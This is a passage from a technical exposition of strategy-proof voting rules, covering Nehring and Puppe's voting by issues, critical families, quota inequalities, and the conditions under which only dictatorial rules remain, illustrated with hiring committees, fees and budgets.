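- If p lacks H, then q lacks it too, since she has not withdrawn support. So q and z share Hᶜ and y lacks it. A voter with peak q gets y if she is honest and z if she reports p, but y is not between q and z.

Either way, somebody can gain by lying. Nehring and Puppe write out only the case in which a voter adds support for H, but the other cases work the same way.

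On a domain that violates R2, more rules can be strategy-proof. In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010) studied voters on a line who always prefer the alternative closer to their peak, whichever side it is on. They found that the strategy-proof rules then include both Moulin's generalised medians and versions of them with jumps. For example, the club could choose between fees of 0 and 100 by majority vote. If preferences depend only on distance, everyone with a peak of 40 prefers 0 to 100, so the club can infer each member's vote from her peak. When a decisive member's peak moves from 60 to 40, the fee drops from 100 to 0. The outcome loses the property "at least 30", although support for that property has not changed. R2 would require an ordering with peak 40 that ranks 100 above 0, and a member with that ordering would report 60 to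 get 100.

### From monotonicity to coalitions

The remaining step is to find the winning coalitions of a monotone, onto rule. Let a group W win for H if the outcome has H at some combination of peaks where exactly the members of W support H. By monotonicity, the outcome then has H whenever all members of W support H, whether or not others do too. Whether the outcome has H therefore depends only on who supports H.

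The coalitions also satisfy the condition on negations. Suppose exactly the voters in W support H. If the outcome has H, then W wins for H. If it lacks H, then Wᶜ wins for Hᶜ. The two groups cannot both win, because the outcome would then have both H and Hᶜ. Since the rule is onto, every property belongs to some outcome, so at least one group wins for it. Hence the group of all voters wins for every property, and the empty group never wins.

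Conversely, voting by issues with consistent coalitions is monotone because adding supporters to a winning coalition leaves it winning. It is also onto because a peak shared by all voters wins on every property. By the previous steps it is therefore strategy-proof, which completes the proof. The argument derives separate votes on each property from strategy-proofness and enough variety in preferences, rather than assuming them.

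### The same rules on a line

Moulin's phantom voters and winning coalitions are two ways to describe the same onto rules, and Jennings and colleagues show how to translate between them. Let α(S) be the fee that results when the members of S report the highest possible fee and everybody else reports the lowest. Then S is a winning coalition for "the fee is at least a" exactly when α(S) ≥ a.

In the five-member club with phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, one member can secure a fee of 20, two members 40, and so on up to 100 for all five. With the peaks 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, the votes are:

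| Property | Votes needed | Votes received |
|---|---|---|
| at least 20 | 1 | 4 |
| at least 30 | 2 | 3 |
| at least 40 | 2 | 2 |
| at least 50 | 3 | 2 |
| at least 60 | 3 | 2 |

The fee is 40, as it was when we took the median of the peaks and phantoms.

Jennings and colleagues also extend the median formula to rules that treat voters unequally. Their formula uses the values of α for the empty group, the voter with the highest peak, the two voters with the highest peaks, and so on up to the group of all voters. The outcome is the median of these n + 1 values and the n peaks. Suppose partner 1 in a firm can secure a fee of 100 alone, while partners 2 and 3 can secure 50 together but neither can secure more than 0 alone. If their peaks are 20, 70 and 90, the four values of α are 0, 0, 50 and 100, and the median of all seven numbers is 50.

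A third description, the grading curve, is the easiest to apply when all voters count equally. An increasing function g gives the share of voters needed for each fee. The outcome is the highest fee y for which at least a share g(y) of voters have peaks of y or more. The club's evenly spaced phantoms correspond to g(y) = y/100, so the fee is the highest y for which at least y per cent of the members want a fee of y or more. The same curve works for a club of any size, while phantoms have to be repositioned when the number of members changes.

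In Jennings and colleagues' comparison, the curve form also needs the least computation. Working directly with coalitions may require searching all 2ⁿ groups of voters. But coalitions also work for properties that do not lie along a line, which is why Nehring and Puppe's theorem uses them.

### Voters who are indifferent

Theorem 2 assumes that orderings have no ties, but a resident who cares only about how far a clinic is from her ideal site is indifferent between two equally distant sites. Anno (2010), in *A Characterization of the Generalized Voting by Issues*, showed that the onto, strategy-proof rules are still voting by issues when such ties are allowed, provided that each voter has a single peak and, for any two alternatives x and y, strictly prefers x to y if x lies between her peak and y. Besides R1 and R2, Anno requires that each alternative is the peak of at least one ordering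 without ties.

This needed a new proof because Nehring and Puppe's induction can fail when there are ties. The induction replaces each ordering by its restriction to a smaller menu. Without ties, two orderings with the same restriction must lead to the same outcome, because they have the same best item on the menu. If several items tie for best, a rule's choice among them might depend on how the voter ranks alternatives that are not on the menu. Anno avoids the restriction by working from the start with rules that need not be onto. The resulting generalised voting by issues, in which some properties may win or lose whatever the voters report, covers all strategy-proof rules whose possible outcomes form a gated set. Barberà, Massó and Neme had shown that a similar description holds for other sets of outcomes in products of lines, but Anno left open whether one holds in every property space.

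Indifference at the top of an ordering is a more serious problem. Ju (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings*, considers yes-or-no decisions on several projects when voters may be indifferent to some of them. Suppose the rule adopts every project voter 1 likes and rejects every project she dislikes. It adopts the projects she is indifferent to if she prefers a library to a pool, and rejects them otherwise. She always gets one of her best outcomes, so she has no reason to lie. Yet whether the projects she is indifferent to are adopted depends on how she ranks the library and the pool, and that ranking can change without changing which projects she likes or dislikes.

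Ju therefore adds two requirements. The outcome may depend only on which projects each voter likes, dislikes or is indifferent to, and a voter who is indifferent to a project must not influence the decision on it. The remaining strategy-proof rules still decide each project separately, but they compare its supporters with its opponents. For example, a town may build the pool if more residents want it than oppose it, however many are indifferent. Requiring a fixed number of yes votes would in effect count the indifferent residents as opponents.

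Similar problems arise on a line if some voters are indifferent between all the alternatives. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) describes a rule for levels between 0 and 1 that selects voter 1's peak if she has one. If she is completely indifferent, it selects 0 if voter 2 strictly prefers 0 to 1, and 1 otherwise. The rule is onto and strategy-proof, but it does not depend only on peaks. It can also be inefficient. If voter 2 has the peak 0.5 and prefers 1 to 0, while everyone else is indifferent, the rule selects 1, although 0.5 would be better for voter 2 and no worse for anyone else.

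De and colleagues exclude such rules by also requiring that no two voters can misreport together so that one gains and the other does not lose. With at least three voters, each remaining onto rule has a fixed target, such as 0.4. The outcome is the target if it lies between the lowest and highest peaks, and otherwise the peak nearest to it. If all voters are indifferent, the rule selects a fixed default. These rules are efficient and treat all voters alike, but they are only a small part of Moulin's family and do not include the ordinary median.

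### Coalitions that select nothing

Theorem 2 reduces finding a strategy-proof rule to choosing winning coalitions, but it does not establish which choices are consistent. Suppose three voters with unrestricted preferences choose among x, y and z, so that the properties are "is x", "is not x" and the corresponding pairs for y and z. They decide each property by majority, which satisfies the condition on negations because the number of voters is odd. If the peaks of voters 1, 2 and 3 are x, y and z respectively, then "is not x" wins with the votes of voters 2 and 3, and "is not y" and "is not z" also win by two votes to one. Every alternative lacks one of these winning properties, so the procedure selects nothing.

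The hiring committee would have the same problem if every applicant needed two votes. With peaks a, b and c, each applicant would get one vote, so "A out", "B out" and "C out" would all win. In both examples, three properties that cannot all hold each win with the support of a different pair of voters, and no voter belongs to all three pairs. Nehring and Puppe's condition for consistency, the Intersection Property, excludes exactly such combinations of winning coalitions.

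## Setting quotas so that the winning properties fit together

To keep the winning properties from contradicting each other, Nehring and Puppe identify the minimal sets of properties that cannot all hold, and restrict the winning coalitions for the properties in each set. If all voters count equally, the restrictions become inequalities on the number of votes each property needs.

### Critical families

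A critical family is a set of properties such that no alternative has all of them, but if any one is removed, some alternative has all the rest. In the hiring problem, {A out, B out, C out} is critical because the committee cannot reject all three applicants but can reject any two by hiring the third. The set {A in, A out, B in} is not critical, because removing "B in" leaves "A in" and "A out", which no alternative has together. A property and its negation always form a critical family, which Nehring and Puppe call trivial.

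We can find all critical families by working up from the smallest. The critical pairs are the pairs of properties that no alternative combines. The critical triples are those that no alternative has in full and that contain no critical pair. Larger critical families are likewise the sets that no alternative has in full and that contain no smaller critical family. In the hiring problem, any two properties from different issues occur together in some outcome, so the only critical pairs are trivial. Among the triples with one property from each issue, only {A out, B out, C out} occurs in no outcome, so it is the only non-trivial critical family.

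| Problem | Non-trivial critical families | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A fee on a line | "at least 50" with "at most 30", and similar pairs | A fee of at least 50 is not at most 30 |
| Three or more alternatives, unrestricted preferences | "is x" with "is y", for any two alternatives; all the properties "is not x" together | The group cannot choose two alternatives, and it must choose one |
| At least one of A, B and C | "A out", "B out" and "C out" | If the committee rejects two applicants, it must hire the third |
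| Yes-or-no questions with all combinations possible | None | The answers do not constrain each other |

### The Intersection Property

Take a critical family {G₁, …, Gₗ} and choose a winning coalition Wⱼ for each property Gⱼ in it. The Intersection Property requires that these coalitions have a common member,

W₁ ∩ … ∩ Wₗ ≠ ∅,

for every critical family and every choice of winning coalitions. Nehring and Puppe's Theorem 3 states that a rule on a rich domain is strategy-proof and onto if and only if it is voting by issues with the Intersection Property. Since they had already shown that such rules are voting by issues with consistent coalitions, it remains to show that the Intersection Property is equivalent to consistency.

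Suppose first that the property fails, so some critical family has winning coalitions W₁, …, Wₗ with no common member. Each voter is missing from at least one of these coalitions, say Wⱼ. Because the family is critical, some alternative has every property in it except Gⱼ. Let this be her peak. Every member of each coalition then supports that coalition's property, so all the properties in the family win. No alternative has all of them, so the procedure selects nothing. For the three-member committee that requires two votes for each applicant, this construction gives the peaks a, b and c from the earlier example.

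Conversely, suppose the procedure selects nothing for some combination of peaks. Then no alternative has all the winning properties. If we remove properties from this set one at a time for as long as no alternative has all the remaining ones, we are left with a critical family. The supporters of each property in this family form a winning coalition. If the Intersection Property held, some voter would belong to all these coalitions, and her peak would have every property in the family, which is impossible.

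Trivial families need no separate check. If a winning coalition for H and one for Hᶜ had no common member, the voters outside the first would also form a winning coalition for Hᶜ, which the condition on negations forbids.

### From coalitions to numbers of votes

Under an anonymous rule, only the size of a coalition matters. Let m(H) be the quota of H, meaning the smallest number of votes that carries it. With n voters, a quota rule is consistent if and only if

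- m(H) + m(Hᶜ) = n + 1 for every property H, and
- the numbers n − m(H), added up over the members of any critical family, come to less than n.

The equation holds because H loses when it has at most m(H) − 1 votes, and Hᶜ then has at least n + 1 − m(H). The inequality uses the fact that a smallest winning coalition for H leaves out n − m(H) voters. If these numbers add up to less than n, some voter belongs to all the coalitions. Otherwise, one can choose the coalitions so that each voter is missing from at least one.

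In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) prove the same inequality for groups that judge logically connected statements. In their version, the quotas in a critical family with l members must sum to more than n(l − 1). They also split the equation into two parts. If the quotas for an issue's two sides sum to at most n + 1, at least one side always wins, and if they sum to more than n, both sides never win. A group that must choose one alternative needs both parts, but a group that may leave questions open can do without the first. Such a group could require unanimity for every statement without ever contradicting itself.

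*Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) gives a small example. Three voters may choose x, y or neither, but not both. If one vote is enough to elect each object, two votes for x and one for y elect both. Because {x in, y in} is a critical family, the two quotas must sum to more than three, so a quota of two for each object prevents this.

When one property entails another, the inequality means that the weaker property must not need more votes than the stronger one. Suppose our five-member club required four votes for "at least 40" but only two for "at least 50". With the peaks 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, each property would get two votes. "At least 50" would pass and "at least 40" would fail, so the fee would have to be at least 50 but below 40. On a line, as Jennings and colleagues confirm, this ordering of the winning coalitions is the only condition. Likewise,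 if Nehring and Puppe's union of states cannot decide defence policy by majority without also deciding foreign policy that way, the proposal to decide foreign policy by majority must not need more votes than the one for defence.

If every combination of answers is possible, the quotas only have to satisfy the equation. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) restates the resulting rule for choosing a set of objects when preferences are separable, under which each object may have any quota from 1 to n, regardless of the other quotas.

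At the other extreme, take three alternatives and unrestricted preferences, and let m(x), m(y) and m(z) be the votes needed for "is x", "is y" and "is z". Any two of these quotas must sum to at least n + 1, because two alternatives cannot both be chosen, so all three sum to at least 3(n + 1)/2. They must also sum to at most n + 2, because the three alternatives cannot all be rejected. With two or more voters, no quotas satisfy both bounds, so no anonymous rule is possible. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also implies this.

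### Three applicants and ten votes

Let m(A), m(B) and m(C) be the numbers of votes needed to hire each applicant. Rejecting A then takes n + 1 − m(A) votes, so "A out" contributes m(A) − 1 to the inequality. For the family {A out, B out, C out} this gives

(m(A) − 1) + (m(B) − 1) + (m(C) − 1) < n, or m(A) + m(B) + m(C) ≤ n + 2.

We can confirm this by counting votes. The committee rejects everybody only if each applicant falls at least one vote short of her quota, so the three together get at most m(A) + m(B) + m(C) − 3 votes. But every member wants at least one applicant, so there are at least n votes.

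With ten members, the quotas may sum to at most 12. The committee can require four votes for each applicant, because three rejected applicants would then have at most nine votes between them, and ten members cast at least ten. Four is the highest quota that all three applicants can share. There are 220 admissible combinations of quotas, including 6, 5 and 1. At most one applicant can need a majority, since two quotas of six already sum to 12 and the third must be at least 1.

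With nine members, the quotas can add up to at most 11, so quotas of 4, 4 and 4 fail. If three members want only A, three only B and three only C, each applicant is one vote short, and the committee has to reject everybody. The committee can use 3, 3 and 3 or 4, 4 and 3 instead. It can also decide on two applicants by majority, requiring five votes each, if a single vote is enough to hire the third.

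These limits apply only if all members count equally. Suppose the ten-member committee rejects an applicant exactly when the chair and at least five others oppose her. It then hires anyone who has the chair's vote or the votes of five other members. The chair belongs to every coalition that can carry a rejection, so the Intersection Property holds. An applicant whom the chair opposes now needs five votes instead of four, but the chair alone can hire any applicant.

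A nine-member committee might keep the quotas 4, 4, 4 and avoid the deadlock by voting on A, B and C in turn, hiring C automatically if it has rejected the other two. In the deadlock example, it then hires C alone. But a member who wants only A, and prefers B alone to C alone, can vote for B instead. B then has four votes, and the committee hires B alone. Dietrich and List show that, in essence, such sequential rules are strategy-proof only if the order of the votes never affects the result, which requires quotas that fit together even without the sequence.

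Another common way to keep the results consistent is to vote only on some basic questions and derive the answers to the rest. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) shows that deciding whether a voter can gain by lying under this procedure is NP-complete, so no known fast method works in all cases. This difficulty offers little protection in a small committee, where a member can try every possible vote.

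### Why a quota of one third needs care

Rules often state quotas as shares of the voters, so that they apply to groups of any size. In Nehring and Puppe's version, a property H wins if more than a share q(H) of the voters support it, or if all do when q(H) = 1. These shares yield a consistent rule if

- q(H) + q(Hᶜ) = 1 for every property H,
- the numbers 1 − q(H), added up over any critical family, come to at most 1, and
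- q(H) · n is never a whole number other than 0 or n.

For the three applicants, the second condition says that the hiring shares may sum to at most 1, which suggests one third each. With nine members, however, one third of the votes is exactly three, which violates the last condition. An applicant with three votes does not have more than a third in favour, but she does not have more than two thirds against her either. The committee has to count such a tie one way or the other, and if it counts it as a rejection, the quota becomes four and the rule can fail. The comparison for several committee sizes is:

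| Members | Highest admissible sum | "At least a third": votes each, sum | "More than a third": votes each, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 3, sum 9 | 4, sum 12: fails |
| 10 | 12 | 4, sum 12 | 4, sum 12 |
| 11 | 13 | 4, sum 12 | 4, sum 12 |
| 12 | 14 | 4, sum 12 | 5, sum 15: fails |

A quota of "at least a third" always works, but "more than a third" fails whenever the number of members is divisible by three. In their companion paper on dictatorship and anonymity, Nehring and Puppe use "at least a third" for this example, but state the general inequality for shares without the whole-number condition. Anyone using that formula has to add the condition.

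For this test, m(H) votes out of n count as a share of (m(H) − 1)/(n − 1), rather than m(H)/n. Four votes out of ten become 3/9, and three such shares sum to exactly 1. Four votes out of nine become 3/8, and three such shares sum to more than 1.

### A checklist with a second example

Suppose the ten-member committee must still hire at least one applicant, but A and B are relatives and it may hire at most one of them. Nehring and Puppe solve this case in shares. In numbers of votes, the steps are:

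1. **List the critical families.** The non-trivial ones are {A in, B in} and {A out, B out, C out}.
2. **Write the inequalities.** The first family requires m(A) + m(B) ≥ 11, and the second requires m(A) + m(B) + m(C) ≤ 12.
3. **Solve them.** Since m(C) is at least 1, the only solutions have m(C) = 1 and m(A) + m(B) = 11. A single vote must therefore be enough to hire C.
4. **Check whole numbers.** The relatives cannot have equal quotas, because 11 is odd. The committee could require five votes for A and six for B. With nine members the sum would be 10, and both could need an ordinary majority of five.
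5. **Test a worst case.** For each critical family, give every voter a peak that lacks just one of its properties, and spread the voters so that all the properties come as close as possible to winning. Here, let five members want only A and five only B. With quotas of 5, 6 and 1, the committee hires A. With 6, 6 and 1, it would have to reject everybody.

A small additional constraint can also shift power. The committee could require four votes for C if there were no constraint about relatives, but with that constraint, every anonymous, strategy-proof and onto voting rule lets any single member have C hired.

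### When the list of families is long

The first step is usually the hardest. With K yes-or-no issues, a candidate for a non-trivial family contains at most one side of each issue, which gives 3ᴷ − 1 candidates, excluding the empty family. That is 26 for three issues, about 59,000 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. A partial list can be enough to show that proposed quotas fail, but showing that they work requires a complete list, because a single missing family could be one where the quotas produce a contradiction.

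Checking quotas against many critical families need not take many calculations. If a committee must hire at least k of K applicants, Nehring and Puppe show that every set of K − k + 1 rejections is critical. If it must hire at least ten of twenty, there are 167,960 such families, each with eleven rejections. The committee only has to check the inequality for the eleven applicants with the highest hiring quotas, because if that one holds, so do all the others. With 50 voters and the same quota of m votes for every applicant, this inequality is 11(m − 1) < 50, so the quota can be at most five votes. Upper limits on the number of hires add further critical families and can restrict the quotas much more.

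With an odd number of voters, deciding every property by majority is consistent exactly when no critical family has more than two members. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves this, as Nehring and Puppe had done in other terms. To check whether majority voting is consistent, one therefore only has to look for a critical family with three or more members.

Constraints can also be written as logical formulas, such as "A or B or C". *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* (2019) describes the forms that such a formula can take when the constraint allows some anonymous rule. A computer can recognise these forms in time proportional to the formula's length. If the group has only a list of possible outcomes, and the list allows some anonymous rule, a computer can construct a formula in one of these forms in time polynomial in the list's length.

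However, the anonymous rules in this result need not be monotone, so they need not be strategy-proof. Suppose a three-member council must adopt either exactly one of three measures or all three. It could adopt each measure that an odd number of members support, and the outcome would always satisfy the constraint. But a measure with one supporter would be defeated if it gained a second. No quotas satisfy the inequalities here.

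### The earlier intersection property

Barberà, Massó and Neme (1997), in *Voting under Constraints*, had already characterised consistency by a condition they called the intersection property. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, restate it for alternatives that vary continuously and concede that it is "not a simple condition". Checking the property involves comparing each impossible combination of answers with every finite collection of possible ones, and each comparison restricts the winning coalitions.

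In the hiring problem, the only impossible combination is to hire nobody, but the seven possible outcomes form 127 non-empty collections, each of which gives a requirement. The requirement from {a, b, c} is that winning coalitions for "A out", "B out" and "C out" have a common member. The other 126 requirements follow from this one. Nehring and Puppe's version omits them because it uses only minimal sets of incompatible properties.

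The difference also shows in an example from the 1998 paper, which we can restate as dividing a budget of 80,000 euros between two projects in steps of 10,000. Three members have the peaks (50, 20), (40, 20) and (20, 50), in thousands. The first project gets the highest amount that at least two members support, and the second gets the highest amount that at least one supports. The result, (40, 50), exceeds the budget. The 1998 paper detects the problem by comparing an unaffordable division with two affordable ones. With critical families, we need only note that "at least 40 for the first" and "at least 50 for the second" cannot both hold, so their quotas must sum to more than three. Requiring two votes for the second project as well solves the problem and changes the outcome to (40, 20).

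## Testing whether only dictatorship survives

When no quotas satisfy the inequalities, a group cannot treat its members equally, but a reasonable rule might still exist that gives some members more weight than others. Nehring and Puppe therefore also asked which property spaces allow only dictatorships. Their test traces how critical families link the winning coalitions of different properties, and for many problems it takes only a few lines.

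### Conditional entailment

A property H conditionally entails a property G, written H → G, if H ≠ Gᶜ and some critical family contains both H and Gᶜ. The other members of that family are the condition. An alternative that has all of them may or may not have G, but if it also has H, it must have G. For the committee that must hire at least one of three applicants, the critical family {A out, B out, C out} gives "A out" → "B in", because if the committee rejects C, then rejecting A means it must hire B. If the family has only two members, H entails G without any condition, as "the fee is at least 50" entails "the fee is at least 40".

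If H → G, every coalition that wins for H also wins for G. Suppose instead that W wins for H but not for G. By the condition on negations, the voters outside W then win for Gᶜ. But H and Gᶜ belong to the same critical family, so the Intersection Property requires any coalition that wins for H to share a member with any coalition that wins for Gᶜ, and W shares none with the voters outside it. For example, if there are ten members and each applicant needs four votes to be hired, it takes seven votes to reject A, and any seven members can also hire B.

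Nehring and Puppe call this the Contagion Lemma because it also holds along chains. If H → G and G → K, every coalition that wins for H also wins for K, even if no critical family connects H and K directly. A chain can lead from a property to its own negation.

### Total blockedness

A property space is totally blocked if chains of conditional entailment lead from every property to every other. Nehring and Puppe proved that, on a rich domain, every strategy-proof and onto rule is dictatorial if and only if the property space is totally blocked.

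The six-point cycle shows how the proof works. Suppose that the committee must hire one or two of the applicants A, B and C. There are two non-trivial critical families, {A out, B out, C out} and {A in, B in, C in}, and they produce this chain:

A out → B in → C out → A in → B out → C in → A out.

The link from "A out" to "B in" holds if the committee rejects C, because it must hire somebody. The link from "B in" to "C out" holds if it hires A, because it cannot hire everybody. The other four links work the same way.

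A coalition that wins for one property also wins for the next property in the chain. Since the chain returns to its start, all six properties have the same winning coalitions. The condition on negations then implies that, for any group of voters, either the group or everyone outside it wins, but not both.

Next, if V and W are winning coalitions, the voters in both also form a winning coalition. Otherwise the remaining voters would form a winning coalition U. We could then let V carry "A out", W carry "B out" and U carry "C out". No voter belongs to all three, so this would violate the Intersection Property.

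Because the number of voters is finite, repeatedly intersecting winning coalitions gives a winning coalition D that is contained in all the others. The empty coalition never wins, so D contains some voter i. The coalition of everyone except i does not contain D, so it does not win. Hence i wins alone for every property, and the outcome is always her peak.

The same argument covers every totally blocked space, because each has a critical family with at least three members. If all critical families were pairs, every link would be an outright entailment, and a chain from H to Hᶜ would imply that every alternative with H lacks H, which is impossible. If the family has more than three members, we let all voters support the remaining ones.

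Nehring and Puppe's own proof uses a "Veto Lemma" that also applies when a space is not totally blocked. If G₁, G₂ and G₃ belong to one critical family, and every coalition that wins for G₁ᶜ also wins for G₂, then some voter can secure G₃ᶜ alone. In the earlier example with two relatives, A and B, the committee cannot hire both, so "A in" entails "B out". Applied to {A out, B out, C out}, the lemma implies that some member can single-handedly get C hired. We saw this for rules that treat all members alike, but it holds for every strategy-proof and onto rule.

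For the converse, Nehring and Puppe construct a non-dictatorial rule whenever some chain is missing:

- If a chain leads from some property H to its negation but none leads back, the group requires unanimity for each property of this kind and a single vote for its negation. One voter decides everything else.
- If there is no such property but the issues fall into separate groups that share no critical family, a different voter can decide each group of issues.
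- If no property is connected with its negation in both directions, the group can pick a suitable status quo. One vote is enough for each of its properties, and departing from any of them takes unanimity.

These rules prove that dictatorship is avoidable, but few groups would want to use them.

### Problems that leave only dictatorships

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows from the same chain. With three alternatives and unrestricted preferences, we have

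is x → is not y → is z → is not x → is y → is not z → is x.

The first link holds because the group cannot choose both x and y. The second holds because, if the group has excluded x, excluding y leaves only z. The three properties "is not x", "is not y" and "is not z" form the critical family that the rest of the proof needs. With more alternatives, "is not y" entails "is z" if the group has excluded all the others, and such links again connect every property with every other. With two alternatives, "is x" and "is not y" are the same property, so there are no links and majority voting remains possible.

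Many domains besides the unrestricted one are totally blocked. Nehring and Puppe show that a committee choosing among three or more applicants is left with only dictatorships whenever it must hire at least one and cannot hire them all, whatever the exact limits. With ten applicants and no tighter limits, these conditions exclude just 2 of the 1,024 combinations. If the committee were allowed to hire everybody, it could avoid dictatorship by hiring each applicant who has at least a tenth of the votes.

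The six stops on the town's circular bus route also form the six-point cycle. Only dictatorships survive there too, although residents' preferences vary much less than the unrestricted domain allows.

The result sometimes depends on a detail of voters' preferences. Suppose a council divides a fixed budget between two projects and a reserve, and each member's total benefit is the sum of her benefits from the three. If a further euro in the reserve is always worth the same to a member, her preferences fit a grid with one line for each project, and quota rules are possible, as in the earlier budget example. If the value of a further euro instead falls as the reserve grows, her best amount for one project depends on how much is spent on the other, and a division lies between two others only if its total spending lies between theirs. Nehring and Puppe find that this space is totally blocked.

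One can prove that a space is totally blocked by finding enough links, as in the chains above, without listing every critical family.

### A second route through menus

Another test in Nehring and Puppe's 2007 paper uses menus instead of critical families. A voter's menu is the set of outcomes she can obtain given the other voters' reports. Nehring and Puppe show that under a strategy-proof, peaks-only rule on a rich domain, every menu is a gated set. This means that for every alternative x, the menu contains a "gate" that lies between x and everything else in the menu. A voter with peak x gets this gate if she reports honestly.

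The full set of alternatives and each single alternative are always gated. If there are at least three alternatives and no other gated sets, every strategy-proof and onto rule is dictatorial. We can prove this for two voters. As in the peaks-only proof, voter 2's menu always contains voter 1's peak. So when voter 1 reports the peak p, the menu is either p alone or the full set. If it is p alone for every p, voter 1 is a dictator.

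Otherwise, some report p leaves voter 2 the full menu. Let r be any other report of voter 1, and let q be an alternative different from both p and r. If voter 1 reports p and voter 2 reports q, the outcome is q. Voter 1 would have got p if her menu contained it, so her menu is not full and must contain only q. The outcome is therefore also q when she reports r and voter 2 reports q. So when voter 1 reports r, voter 2's menu contains both r and q, and is therefore full. Voter 2 has the full menu whatever voter 1 reports, and is a dictator.

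With unrestricted preferences, a menu that contains two items but not z cannot have a gate for z, because no alternative lies between two others. The test also covers the council that must take one of six measures, each of which has an opposite. But it can miss dictatorial domains. In the six-point cycle, the menu {a, ab} is gated because ab is the gate for b and bc, and a is the gate for c and ac. The test is therefore inconclusive, although the space is totally blocked.

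### Showing that a dictatorship is avoidable

Showing that a space is not totally blocked may require working out all the chains, but Nehring and Puppe point out a shortcut that often works. If a property belongs to no critical family except the pair it forms with its negation, no link starts from it, so the space cannot be totally blocked. "A in" is such a property when the committee must hire at least one applicant but may hire them all.

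A similar shortcut exists for constraints written as formulas. *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* implies that a non-dictatorial monotone rule exists if some question always appears without a "not" or always with one, as A does in "A or B or C". Such a rule also exists if the questions fall into two groups that no clause of the formula connects. For formulas that meet neither condition, the paper describes a more general version of the first, which a computer can check quickly.

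If neither shortcut applies, checking two voters is enough. Kirousis, Kolaitis and Livieratos (2015) prove in *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue* that a space is totally blocked exactly when two voters have no non-dictatorial rule that decides each issue separately and always picks an answer at least one of them supports. For each yes-or-no issue, there are only four such options: voter 1 decides, voter 2 decides, one yes is enough, or both must say yes. With three issues, two of the 64 combinations are dictatorships. If any of the other 62 always produces a possible outcome, the space is not totally blocked.

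### How little a non-dictatorial rule may offer

Suppose voters choose among a Green, a Socialist, a Democrat and a Republican. The Green and the Socialist are both to the left of the Democrat, who is to the left of the Republican, but there is no agreed order between the Green and the Socialist. Voters whose favourite is the Green or the Socialist prefer the Democrat to the Republican, and those whose favourite is the Republican rank the Democrat second. Voters may otherwise rank the candidates in any order.

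Nehring and Puppe use this example to show how weak a non-dictatorial rule can be. The property "is not the Republican" belongs to no non-trivial critical family, because the Democrat shares all the Republican's listed properties except "is the Republican". The space is therefore not totally blocked. One of the resulting rules, for 101 voters, is:

| Voter 1's favourite | Winner |
|---|---|
| Green, Socialist or Democrat | Voter 1's favourite |
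| Republican, and at least 50 others agree | Republican |
| Republican, and fewer than 50 others agree | Democrat |

Voter 1 is not a dictator, since she cannot elect the Republican on her own. But the other hundred voters can affect the outcome only when the Republican is her first choice, and then they can decide only whether she gets her first or second choice.

No other strategy-proof and onto rule does much better. None of the Green, the Socialist and the Democrat is between the other two, so the entailments are the same as with three alternatives and unrestricted preferences. One voter therefore decides alone among these three. She can elect the Green on her own, and the Green and the Republican cannot both win, so the Intersection Property requires her to belong to every coalition that elects the Republican, though the others can still block him when she supports him.

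In the example, a non-dictatorial rule is possible because everyone who favours the Republican ranks the Democrat second. Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, show that a condition of this kind, the unique seconds property, characterises the non-dictatorial domains among those they call unidimensional.

Even this limited freedom disappears if a Libertarian and a religious Fundamentalist join the race to the right of the Republican, again with no agreed order between them. One voter then decides alone among the three candidates on the left, and one voter decides alone among the three on the right. If these were different voters, the first could elect the Green while the second elected the Fundamentalist. So they must be the same voter, who turns out to be a full dictator.

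### Local dictators

A voter is a local dictator if some part of the domain contains at least two different peaks and the outcome is always her peak when everybody's preferences belong to that part. Nehring and Puppe show that a voter is a local dictator exactly when she can decide some issue alone, in either direction. A rule may have several local dictators. For example, if a committee fills two sets of posts independently, and each set of applicants forms a six-point cycle, one member may decide who fills the first set and another who fills the second. Neither member is then a dictator, although the rest of the committee has no influence.

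One can find local dictators by looking for a smaller problem inside the larger one. A set of alternatives is convex if it consists of all the alternatives with some combination of listed properties. A space is locally blocked if it has a convex subset that is totally blocked on its own. If all voters have their peaks in that subset, they unanimously support the properties that define it, so the outcome is also in the subset. Within the subset, the rule is still strategy-proof and onto, so by the theorem it has a dictator there. The Green, the Socialist and the Democrat form such a subset.

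As another example, suppose that A, B and C are siblings and D is unrelated to them. The committee must hire at least one of the four but at most two of the siblings. No non-trivial critical family contains "D in", so there is a non-dictatorial rule. But if everyone wants to reject D, the committee must hire one or two of A, B and C, and the six ways of doing so form the six-point cycle. One member therefore decides about all three siblings. By the Intersection Property, she must also belong to every coalition that can reject D, so she can have D hired without anyone else's support. The other members can gain only the power to have D hired against her wishes.

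A local dictatorship tends to extend to more alternatives. If a convex part is totally blocked and an alternative outside it has at least two neighbours inside, the smallest convex set containing both the part and that alternative is totally blocked too. This is the idea behind the "linked" domains of Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (2003). The Republican has only one neighbour among the other three candidates, so the dictatorship does not extend to him.

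Checking a space for totally blocked convex parts can miss local dictators. Nehring and Puppe construct a space with six issues that has no such part, yet every strategy-proof and onto rule on it has a local dictator. A space has a strategy-proof and onto rule without a local dictator exactly when it has one that is anonymous.

### Cycles as warning signs

If betweenness corresponds to shortest paths in a network, one can often recognise local dictators from a drawing. We connect every pair of neighbours by a line and look for closed loops:

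- **Convex cycles.** A loop that contains all the shortest paths between its points forces a local dictator unless it has exactly four points.
- **Odd cycles.** Any loop with an odd number of points forces a local dictator, whether it is convex or not.

A loop of four alternatives represents two independent yes-or-no questions, so it allows strategy-proof rules other than dictatorship. For example, voters choosing a stop on a circular bus route can use such a rule if the route has four stops, but if it has three, or five or more, only dictatorships are strategy-proof.

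A loop of six outcomes does not rule out quota rules if it is not convex. When the committee must hire at least one of three applicants, the outcomes a, ab, b, bc, c and ac form a loop, but a shortest path from a to bc goes through abc, which is outside the loop. As we have seen, quota rules exist in this case. If abc is also excluded, the loop is convex and no quota rules exist.

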